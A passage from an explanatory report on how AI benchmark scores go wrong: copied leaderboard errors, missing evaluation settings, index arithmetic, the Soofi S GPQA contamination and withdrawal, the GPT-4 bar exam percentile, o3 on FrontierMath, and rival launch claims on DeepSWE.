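The audit also shows that a first place can mean little. Four of VIDRAFT's 11 leads were smaller than half a point. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its model scored 88.12 and the runner-up 88.00, a difference of about 14 questions out of 12,032. The standard error of the difference is about 0.42 points, more than three times the lead, so chance could easily have produced the lead. On AIME 2026, VIDRAFT's entry scored 100 using the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem. The model's average accuracy was 98.75.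 The runner-up scored 97.70, and if that figure is an ordinary average, the like-for-like lead is 1.05 points instead of 2.30.

People also make mistakes when they copy scores. *Structural Problems in AI Benchmarking*, a post that argues for a unified leaderboard, lists three cases, given here with the post's corrections.

| Model and benchmark | Score on some leaderboards | Corrected score | Error |
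|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | 68.8% | −31.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 | 88.1% | 77.1% | +11.0 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex on SWE-Bench Pro | 78.2% | 57.0% | +21.2 points |

According to *Structural Problems in AI Benchmarking*, the GPT-5.3 Codex error arose because someone confused SWE-Bench Pro with SWE-bench Verified, an easier programming test with a similar name. These errors are larger than most of the effects of gaming and contamination discussed above, and they can lower a model's reported score as well as raise it. They are also much easier to correct, because anyone can compare the copied score with the original, as the post did for Gemini 3.1 Pro using Google DeepMind's model card and the benchmark's website.

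### What 102,000 collected results show

Some of the best evidence on how scores accumulate comes from Batzner and colleagues, who built a shared database of results from leaderboards, papers and the logs of test software. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results. Each record lists who reported the score and whether it came from a document or directly from a test run. The database keeps repeated and conflicting scores, including two for LLaMA 65B, and leaves users to sort them out.

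Reuel and colleagues used this database for Evaluation Cards, which show scores together with warnings about missing or conflicting information. They matched the different names people use for the same model or benchmark, then analysed about 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. Most of the analysis concerns 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark or part of one, and a scoring rule.

The study's test for reproducibility requires very little, yet 96.5% of these combinations lacked a basic setting. An ordinary result passes if the record includes the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For an agentic benchmark, the record must also include the test software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. The test does not require the exact wording of the prompt, so even a result that passes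 may be impossible to repeat.

Developers' own entries were missing the most settings. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database had scores from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained 0.0%. Because the developers' figure is exactly zero, some settings were probably lost in collection, perhaps when developers had described them on a separate page. Whether the settings were lost or never reported, people who use the database can't see them there.

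Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs, or about 900, had scores from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues give two very different figures for how often those parties disagreed:

- Of the roughly 900 pairs, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the threshold.
- In the 181 groups mentioned earlier, where several organisations had reported the same part of a benchmark with the same scoring rule, the figure was 51.9%.

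The likely explanation is that most of the 900 pairs had no two directly comparable scores, so they could not show a disagreement. If so, 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, but it is based on only 181 groups.

The threshold is 5% of the scoring scale, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It doesn't account for sampling error. On a 40-question test, a difference of three questions is enough to exceed it.

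Some of the disagreements may also be matching errors. When the researchers checked samples of 200 names, their software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of scoring rules. It may therefore have compared scores from different tests in some cases and missed real disagreements in others. One of the study's examples is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

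Disagreement also varies by benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and the scores differed by more than the threshold for only six. This agreement is reassuring if the organisations ran the test separately, but some may have copied each other's scores.

The study cannot rule that out, because it counts who reported a score, not who measured it. For example, three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, with results from 84.7% to 98.9%. The lowest came from LLM Stats, which Reuel and colleagues describe as a leaderboard aggregator and which may never have run the test. If other second reports are also copies, the share of pairs with two real measurements is below 1.8%. But the database is incomplete and will be missing some independent measurements.

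### Why copies look like confirmation

In one of the corrections above, *Structural Problems in AI Benchmarking* relies on agreement between websites. It says that "three independent sources", Vellum, NxCode and DataCamp, confirmed Claude Opus 4.6's score of 68.8%, but it does not say that any of them ran the test. If all three copied the number from the same announcement, they amount to one source.

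A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose n websites publish a score for the same model. Each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two scores have correlation ρ. The average of the scores then has an error with variance

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

In the square brackets, nσ² comes from the individual errors and n(n − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Adding more scores shrinks the last term of the result, (1 − ρ)σ²/n, but doesn't change ρσ².

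Let σ be 5 points. If ten organisations measure the score separately and their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the error of the average is √(25/10), or about 1.6 points. If nine of them copy the tenth, ρ is 1 and the error of the average is still 5 points.

Reruns of a public benchmark fall between these two cases, because leaked questions and wrong answer keys affect them all alike. Suppose these shared faults cause an error of 4 points, and differences in setup and luck add a separate error of 3 points to each run. The total error in each run is then √(4² + 3²) = 5 points, and ρ is 16/25, or 0.64.

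| Source of the scores | ρ | Error with 2 scores | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements with unrelated errors | 0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Reruns that share the test's faults | 0.64 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Copies of one score | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

After the first few reruns, more reruns hardly help because the 4-point shared error remains. One run on new questions of the same kind would help more than another ninety on the old ones, provided the new test is about as long and as well made.

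Agreement between sources can therefore be misleading. Two separate measurements with errors of 5 points will typically differ by about 7 points (5 × √2), while two copies of one measurement match exactly, so someone who judges a score by how well the sources agree will trust the copies most. Honest reruns of a long test can come close to each other, but they will seldom match to a tenth of a point across many websites, so a perfect match is a reason to look for a common origin.

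If three websites each took a score from the developer's announcement, their agreement suggests that they copied it correctly. So 68.8% is probably the figure that the developer published for Claude Opus 4.6, and the 37.6% on other leaderboards was probably a mistake. But the websites' agreement provides no evidence about whether the developer's measurement was accurate.

### How an error moves an index

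A composite index takes in the errors of its component scores but reduces each one. If the index is a weighted average,

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where the sᵢ are scores and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, then an error of d points in a benchmark with weight w changes the index by wd points. If the 200-question test has a weight of 10%, the 8 points of inflation raise the model's index by 0.8.

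That changes the ranking if the model was less than 0.8 points behind a rival. In general, if the gap between two models is g, the error must exceed g/w to reverse their order. For a gap of 1 point, the limits are as follows.

| Weight of the benchmark | Error needed to overcome a 1-point gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 20 points |
| 10% | more than 10 points |
| 25% | more than 4 points |

This assumes that the rival's score is correct. If both scores are inflated on the same benchmark, only the difference between the two errors can change the models' order. A leak that raised every model's score by 8 points would leave the order unchanged.

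Gaps of a point or less are normal near the top of an index, as with Gemini 3.7 Flash and its three rivals on the Artificial Analysis index. The mix-up over SWE-Bench Pro would matter on an index with similar gaps that was built from copied scores. If the benchmark had a weight of 10%, an error of 21.2 points would add 2.1 points to the index score, lifting a model from 55 to just above 57.

Chance alone can move an index slightly. At a score of 60%, the 40-problem component of the Artificial Analysis index has a standard error of about 7.7 points. The component has a weight of 10%, so it contributes almost 0.8 points to the uncertainty of the index. The index is published in whole numbers, so readers cannot tell whether two models listed one point apart differ by 0.1 points or 1.9.

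Averaging reduces unrelated errors. If nine equally weighted benchmarks each have an independent error of 5 points, the error of the index is 5/√9, or about 1.7 points. But if a developer's training data contained parts of all nine tests, and each score rose by 5 points, the index would also rise by 5. An index therefore gives little protection against a developer that is generally careless with its training data.

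Missing scores cause a different problem for indexes based on published results. Benchmarking-Cultures-25 shows that developers report different benchmarks, so the maker of an index has to decide how to handle the gaps. Suppose a model would score 80, 70 and 40 on three benchmarks, for an average of 63.3. If the developer never publishes the 40 and the index averages the available scores, the result is 75. The model gains 11.7 points even though both published scores are accurate. Counting a missing score as zero removes the incentive to withhold low scores, but it penalizes a model that nobody has tested yet. Reuel and colleagues describe another approach, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is fitted to the results from many benchmarks. A fitted index can adjust for some models having taken harder tests than others, but it still depends on the scores that go into it.

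Finally, the index can end up back in model cards, where the scores began, as the Artificial Analysis index did in Google DeepMind's, and rivals can copy it from there. When a table contains both an index and one of its components, an error that inflates the component can raise both rows, and a reader may mistake it for two separate good results.

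## What happened to one contaminated score from publication to withdrawal?

In July 2026 a German research consortium published a score of 43.4% for its model Soofi S on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions that Epoch AI had used to check developers' scores. About twelve days later the consortium withdrew the score, because Soofi S had trained on reworded versions of the questions.

Soofi S is largely a public project. Germany's economics ministry contributed around €20 million, according to the deutschland.de article *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026). The German AI Association coordinates the research institutes, universities and companies that built the model. They want to give European firms and authorities a model to run on their own hardware, without depending on American or Chinese suppliers.

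### From the announcement to the press

The Soofi consortium finished training its model on 13 May 2026 and announced its first results on 17 June in a press release, *Soofi kündigt Modell für industrielle KI in Europa an* (2026). The English version claimed top-tier results in English among open models of similar size and said that "in German, it leads the peer group", but it gave no benchmark scores and did not name the peers.

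*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report published on 10 July, listed results on 28 tests. On GPQA Diamond, Soofi S scored 43.4% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 33.8%. The two models have the same architecture, so the team used Nemotron to isolate the effect of its own training data. It called the science result "particularly strong" and credited it mainly to the second phase of training, which used higher-quality text and more reasoning material. However, the training data included the test questions, so the effect the team isolated included any gain from training on them.

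Even without a leak, the 9.6-point lead would have been weak evidence. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the lead equals 19 questions. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 19 points.

On 13 July the news site The Decoder covered the report in *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The article repeated the 9.6-point gain and, like the report, attributed it to the German data recipe. It also reprinted a chart of Soofi S's speed against its "Capability Index", a composite that the consortium had made from its own results.

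Two days later the AI researcher Elie Bakouch found GPQA's test questions in the published training data. The Decoder updated its article the same day, but the update covered a different criticism, that the consortium had trained Soofi S on far more text than is usual for a model of its size.

### How the test got into the practice material

Many benchmarks have a training split, which contains practice questions that developers may train on, and a test split, which they use only for scoring. The consortium took the training splits of 25 benchmarks, reworded the questions in English and German, and added them to the second phase of training as a dataset called QA-base. The Decoder explains that the aim was to teach the model the format of the tests.

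Droste and colleagues openly described QA-base in the July report and pointed to similar material in the training data of two other models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. Training on practice questions isn't contamination, but it can raise a model's scores on those benchmarks more than it improves the model's other work.

GPQA, however, has no training split. On Hugging Face, all its questions have the default label "train", even though people use them only for testing. The consortium's software selected questions by label, so it included the whole test as training material. The questions were then reworded and translated as usual, and Soofi S trained on GPQA questions in both languages.

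After Bakouch's discovery, the consortium audited the rest of QA-base and found the same mistake with three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling. It had not used any of the three to evaluate Soofi S.

The consortium presented the leak as an accident, and the evidence supports this. A team trying to raise its scores would have had little reason to include three tests whose scores it never reported. Publishing the data would also have been unwise, because anyone could find the questions in it.

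### Why the training curves gave no warning

Developers usually test a model repeatedly during training and plot the scores. A sudden jump on one benchmark can reveal a leak. But Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond rose steadily from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 more correct answers, and the rise looked much like the progress on other tests.

The way the consortium mixed its data probably explains why scores did not jump. It shuffled all the sources evenly within each phase, so the model trained on only a few of the leaked questions at a time. Those questions were also only a small part of QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the text for the second phase. The developers added better text on science, mathematics and programming in the same phase, so they expected scores to rise. Each GPQA Diamond score had a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a modest extra gain from the leaked questions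 would have been hard to detect.

The final score did not look suspicious either. Soofi S got 112 of the 198 questions wrong, and another open model, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, scored higher, at 50.0%. A model that had memorised the answer key would have done far better. Seeing reworded questions, perhaps only a few times, may have helped Soofi S answer some of them without causing it to memorise most of the answers.

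The leak could still have been large enough to explain the whole lead over Nemotron. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) examines *soft contamination*, which is training on reworded test questions. According to the summary on the project's page, this raised benchmark scores by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments. The size of the effect depended on how the model was trained, so the result shows what is possible but is not an estimate for Soofi S.

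### What the score added to the index

The Capability Index averaged five components with equal weights: programming, the school mathematics test GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, an average of English tests and an average of German tests. GPQA Diamond therefore counted for 20% of the index, as much as all the English tests together. A lead of 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond adds 0.2 × 9.6, or about 1.9 points, to the index.

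The effect on the published chart was about twice as large, because the consortium first divided each score by the best score on the chart for that test. The best GPQA Diamond score in the report's tables is Qwen3.5's 50.0%. If that was also the best on the chart, Soofi S's 9.6-point lead becomes 19.2% (9.6/50.0) and adds 3.8 points to the index. The division gives the most extra weight to the test with the lowest top score, and makes much less difference for GSM8K, where the best score is 86.5%.

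The index can be approximately rebuilt from the tables in the July report. The rebuilt version uses the average of two English tests, HumanEval and MBPP, for the programming component.

| Component | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Best model | Index points added to Soofi S's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 72.0 | 69.85 | 72.0 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 86.5 | 86.5 | −0.09 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 3.84 |
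| English average | 70.1 | 68.3 | 74.6 | 0.48 |
| German average | 79.1 | 74.9 | 81.6 | 1.03 |
| Total | | | | 5.86 |

GPQA Diamond accounts for 3.84 points of the 5.86-point gap, or 66%. Bakouch put its share at about 70%. The difference may arise because GPQA also counted towards the English average. When the consortium later removed it from that average, Soofi S's lead over Nemotron there fell from 1.8 points to 0.6. Including this effect adds 0.3 index points to GPQA's contribution and brings its share to 71%.

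These figures show how much of the lead would disappear if Soofi S had only matched Nemotron on GPQA Diamond without the leak. They are an upper bound on the effect of the contamination, assuming Soofi S would have done at least that well. If better data would have given it a score of 40% anyway, the leak added only 3.4 points to the score and 1.4 to the index. The effect was larger than these figures if Soofi S would have done worse than Nemotron.

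The contamination formula from earlier cannot measure how much the leak affected the score, because it compares leaked questions with clean ones and the entire test seems to have leaked. The consortium could instead write new questions of the same kind or repeat the second phase of training without the leaked questions. Repeating that phase would take a lot of computing time, since it used about a quarter of the text in a run that took 253,000 GPU-hours.

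### The correction and the consortium's reply

The consortium explained the leak in a revised report published around 22 July. It removed GPQA from the results of all 16 models, not just its own, and recalculated the averages. It also stopped using the Capability Index in the opening figure.

The revision withdrew two more averages, both of which included GPQA and which the July report had called "held-out". The label meant that the team had not used the benchmarks while choosing its training recipe, not that the questions were private. A reader who saw that Soofi S led Nemotron by 6.7 points on the English "held-out" tests could easily have assumed that those tests were protected against contamination.

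The consortium's main defence was that the ranking of the models did not change. The ranking is a fair test of the claim that Soofi S was the best fully open model, meaning one whose developers also publish the training data or the recipe for it. The July report had put Soofi S 2.8 points ahead of Olmo 3 32B on the English average and 6.3 points ahead of Apertus 70B on the German one. But the ranking doesn't show changes in the gaps between models, and Soofi S had lost two-thirds of its English lead over Nemotron.

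Soofi S's lead over Nemotron on the German average did not depend on the German version of GPQA Diamond. Without that benchmark, the lead rose slightly, from 4.2 points to 4.6. The removal cannot explain the rise by itself, because Soofi S had led on the benchmark by 4.5 points, more than its average lead. Something else in the average must have changed too.

The consortium also cited a separate evaluation by Ellamind, which had deliberately kept its questions private. The Decoder reports that this test confirmed the results. Because the questions were private, the test is good evidence that the model's performance didn't come only from leaked questions. It is weaker evidence against other biases, since Ellamind belongs to the consortium and two Ellamind employees worked on the original evaluation. The consortium says it has also published about 152,000 individual results for others to check.

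Its argument that the affected data made up a tiny fraction of the training text is less convincing, because that fraction matters less than how often the questions appeared in training and how much the model learned from them. A 198-question test comes to well under a million tokens, while QA-base has about 3.3 billion. Even 0.05% of the second phase could have held thousands of rewordings of every question.

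Nicolas Flores-Herr, the project's technical lead, argued that the incident supports the open approach, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data were public. Bakouch found the questions five days after the report appeared, which supports this argument. But the consortium had the same data before it published the scores and could have searched them itself.

The consortium has since started to compare training data with test questions directly instead of trusting the labels. The new check looks for identical runs of several words (n-grams). If the consortium runs it on questions before rewording them, the check should catch a repeat of the GPQA mistake. It may miss questions that somebody else has already reworded, because n-gram filters fail to detect paraphrased text, as Spiesberger and colleagues found.

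Contamination may also have affected some of the remaining scores. The same researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3 and found reworded versions of every test problem in MBPP, one of the programming tests on which Soofi S did best. Soofi S trained partly on the same data collections. It beat Nemotron on MBPP by 70.2% to 67.5%, but lost by 31.0% to 38.1% on LBPP, a programming test designed to reduce contamination. Contamination could explain this pattern, but the two tests also differ in other ways, and Nemotron may have seen MBPP problems too.

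### What each page kept

| Page | What it first published | What happened after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Press release by the Soofi consortium, 17 June | A lead in German, with no scores | It had no GPQA score to correct |
| Technical report by Droste and colleagues, 10 July | The 43.4% score, the index and the "held-out" averages | The July revision withdrew the score and the averages, dropped the index from the opening figure and explained the leak |
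| Article by The Decoder, 13 July | The 9.6-point gain and the index chart | An update on 24 July explains the leak, above the unchanged original text and chart |
| Article by Ermisch, 7 September | Better results than similar models on German tasks | It appeared after the correction and mentions neither GPQA nor the leak |

The Decoder's thorough update covers the cause, the other affected benchmarks and the consortium's remedies, and anyone who starts at the top of the page will read it before the old score. But a reader who arrives by searching for "GPQA-Diamond" may land on the original paragraph, which still attributes the gain to the German data recipe. The index chart also remains, without a warning in its caption.

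Other pages about the model never included the faulty score. The Fraunhofer institute IIS, a partner in the project, published the June announcement on its site as *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, without a GPQA figure. The abstract of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* on Hugging Face claimed the highest English and German scores among fully open models, and that claim remained true after the revision.

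Ermisch's article, published more than six weeks after the revised report, praised the project's openness about its training data but did not mention the leak, which would have been the best available example of why that openness is useful. The omission did not make the claim about German false, because GPQA was never the only evidence for it. In the July report, Soofi S came first or tied for first among fully open models on every German test, including one of German language proficiency, where it scored 88.8% and the runner-up 81.2%.

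The phrase "similar models" is the weaker part of the claim. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B is about the same size as Soofi S and also uses only around 3 billion parameters at a time. It scored 81.6% on the July report's German average, compared with 79.1% for Soofi S. A comparison of fully open models excludes Qwen because its developers do not publish their training data, but a company choosing a model for German documents might well consider both.

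## What do news reports add to a score, and what do they leave out?

A headline has room for a model's name, its score and perhaps a rival. The developer's table and footnotes usually contain more, so a reporter has to decide what to leave out.

If two models score 64% and 60% on the 200-question test, the headline "Model A beats model B" leaves out the error range and any difference in test setup, such as extra attempts. Readers may not learn that A's developer measured both scores. If the reporter adds that A did better than most students, the meaning of that claim depends on which students A was compared with.

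The test setup alone can change a score substantially. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. The higher score came from OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. OpenAI discloses the change in a footnote and says it better matches real-world performance. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, though OpenAI may be right about performance for its own customers. Lack of space doesn't justify leaving the setup out of a news report, since the headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, also includes the near-perfect result with OpenAI's software.

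### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

The percentile had a weak basis, since the exam's organisers publish no percentiles and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found a possible source in a footnote by Katz and colleagues, the outside researchers who had tested GPT-4 on the exam. They wrote that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent exam. A chart from the February 2019 Illinois exam fits this description, with 300 points at the 90th percentile.

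It is easier to rank well in February than in July, because many people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the Illinois exam were repeaters, who tend to score much lower. The same 300 points reached only the 70th percentile in July. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against several groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
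|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows rest on the assumption that first-time takers' scores are normally distributed with an average of 287.6. On that basis, about 62 of every 100 first-time takers score below GPT-4's 298 points, and 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the 69 who pass, 31 (62 minus 31) score below GPT-4, which is 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48% instead, perhaps left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

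GPT-4's answers and its 298 points are the same in every row, so the error was in the comparison. The paper contains no evidence of gaming. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, close to the original 75.7%. The essay score is less certain, because the graders were lawyers without the official marking guidelines or training, and at first they did not grade blind. But GPT-4's total was comfortably above the states' pass marks, which Fast Company Middle East puts between 260 and 272.

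VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Their footnote was accurate for the February group. OpenAI's use of the number is harder to defend, because OpenAI called its percentile estimates conservative and didn't say which group it had used.

Martínez names five news articles that repeated the figure, by Koetsier, Caron, Weiss, Wilkins and Patrice, and a paper by the legal scholars Schwarcz and Choi. Koetsier's headline in Forbes was "GPT-4 Beats 90% Of Lawyers Trying To Pass The Bar". This changed the comparison group again, to lawyers, but most people who take the exam aren't lawyers yet. Among those who passed, GPT-4 was slightly below the middle.

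Headlines about the re-estimate could also leave out the comparison group. The headline of Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* also says the model "didn't even break the 70th percentile" without naming a group, although the article explains the problem with repeat takers. Tech Brew (2024) gave the July percentiles for the whole exam and the essays.

### o3 and FrontierMath

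In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI. Most rivals had solved around 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the released o3 solved only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

The gap is about four standard errors, which is far too large to be luck. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it may have arisen because OpenAI used more powerful software around the model, gave it more computing time, or tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch AI used.

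The change in problem sets cannot explain the whole gap between 25% and 10%. A score of 10% on 290 problems means o3 solved about 29. If the newer set contains the older one, o3 would have scored at most 16% on the older set, even if all 29 were among its 180 problems. A score of 25% on that set requires 45 solved problems. At least 9 of the 15 points must therefore come from differences in the model or the setup.

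The model had changed as well, because OpenAI's December result was for a prerelease version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, also found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate, but it was for a system that customers could not use. Crouse sensibly advised readers to check version numbers, but the article shortened the name of another model, o4-mini, to "OpenAI o4".

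Some people also distrusted the 25% because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributing mathematicians had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it, and received this before the o3 announcement. It then announced the partnership but did not yet explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

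Outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement, but later scores provide a partial test. Epoch AI has withheld some solutions from OpenAI and, in Tier 4, the hardest section, some whole problems. A model trained on the solutions OpenAI holds should score higher on the problems they answer than on the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give separate scores for the two groups.

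| Model and section | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems held out by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had seen, but that 10-point difference is well within the range of chance. These results are for later models, so they can't rule out memorisation by the December version of o3. The released o3's low score is some evidence against widespread memorisation, since OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test.

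FrontierMath also had many faulty problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Both of o3's scores came from the uncorrected version. The errors probably affected both scores similarly, so they do not explain the gap, but neither score was a fully accurate measure of o3's ability.

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, have since come close to the maximum. On the old version, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that later in September 2026 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI called the test saturated. A successor uses 68 problems that were still unsolved in August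 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

### Four launches in one week

At the start of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within a few days of each other. Each company published a score on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, and *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) put the scores side by side.

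| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

These figures come from separate tests under conditions that the companies only partly disclosed, even though they look like a ranking. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) explains that Meta ran Muse Spark at its "max" reasoning setting, which developers could not yet use. Two days after the launch, the score was still missing from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026). OpenAI reported each model's best result at any effort setting. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate page for the method.

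The companies' tables give similar DeepSWE scores for older models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 73.7% in OpenAI's table and 74.0% in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. This only weakly confirms the scores, because Meta took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard, and OpenAI may have done the same.

Elsewhere the tables conflict badly. AutomationBench tests whether agents can carry out business tasks from start to finish.

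| Model | AutomationBench in OpenAI's table | In Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 46.7% |

Comparing Muse Spark's 49.6% in Meta's table with Astra's 41.4% in OpenAI's is meaningless. A reporter who combined the tables would find that Muse Spark beats Astra, but Astra beats Opus 5 in OpenAI's table and Opus 5 beats Muse Spark in Meta's, and these three results can't all be right. The two tables' scores for Opus 5 differ by 23.4 points, so the companies probably used different versions of the benchmark, different software or different scoring.

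Leaving out even a benchmark's version number can mislead readers. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Meta's table and 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's. An article that called both tests "Terminal-Bench" would seem to show a sharp drop in the model's command-line ability.

Marie's concern is that a company may run a new test of its own model at the best settings, then compare the score with old or lower-effort results for competitors' models. Marie does not object to reusing published scores in general.

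Several news reports from that week at least identified the source of their numbers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1* attributed the comparisons to OpenAI and mentioned that Fable 5.1 scored higher on a broad intelligence index. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI described Astra as its most intelligent model. Readers of these reports can see who made each claim, but they get no help judging whether the test was fair.

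### Where exaggeration enters

Much of the exaggeration in health research news is already in the press release. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted.

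| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news when the release exaggerated | Share of news when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the article | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The last column shows that journalists also added their own exaggeration, though much less often. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. Some topics may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate.

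*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested this by randomly assigning 312 press releases from nine press offices to stay as they were or to receive more accurate claims, an explicit caution about cause and effect, or both. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the releases were assigned more accurate claims, and in 52% otherwise. The press offices did not always use the new wording, which weakened the test. When the researchers instead sorted the releases by what they actually contained, the gap was much larger, at 60% against 32%. That second comparison was not randomized, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. More careful releases received about as much coverage as the others.

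Strong language in news reports can come from AI companies' announcements. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, Ars Technica's headline mentioned the models' "near-human" abilities. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, called the headline breathless, but the phrase came from Anthropic's own announcement, and the headline labelled it as a claim.

Chan also shows how an accurate score can mislead. OpenAI announced that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, 1.9 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o had worked through each question step by step, but OpenAI's figures for the other models came from tests in which they had not. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, a lead of 0.4 points. OpenAI mentioned GPT-4o's method in a caption but did not say that the other models were tested differently. Chan thinks that specific claims about benchmarks are almost always correct, but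 that the headline claims based on them are often misleading.

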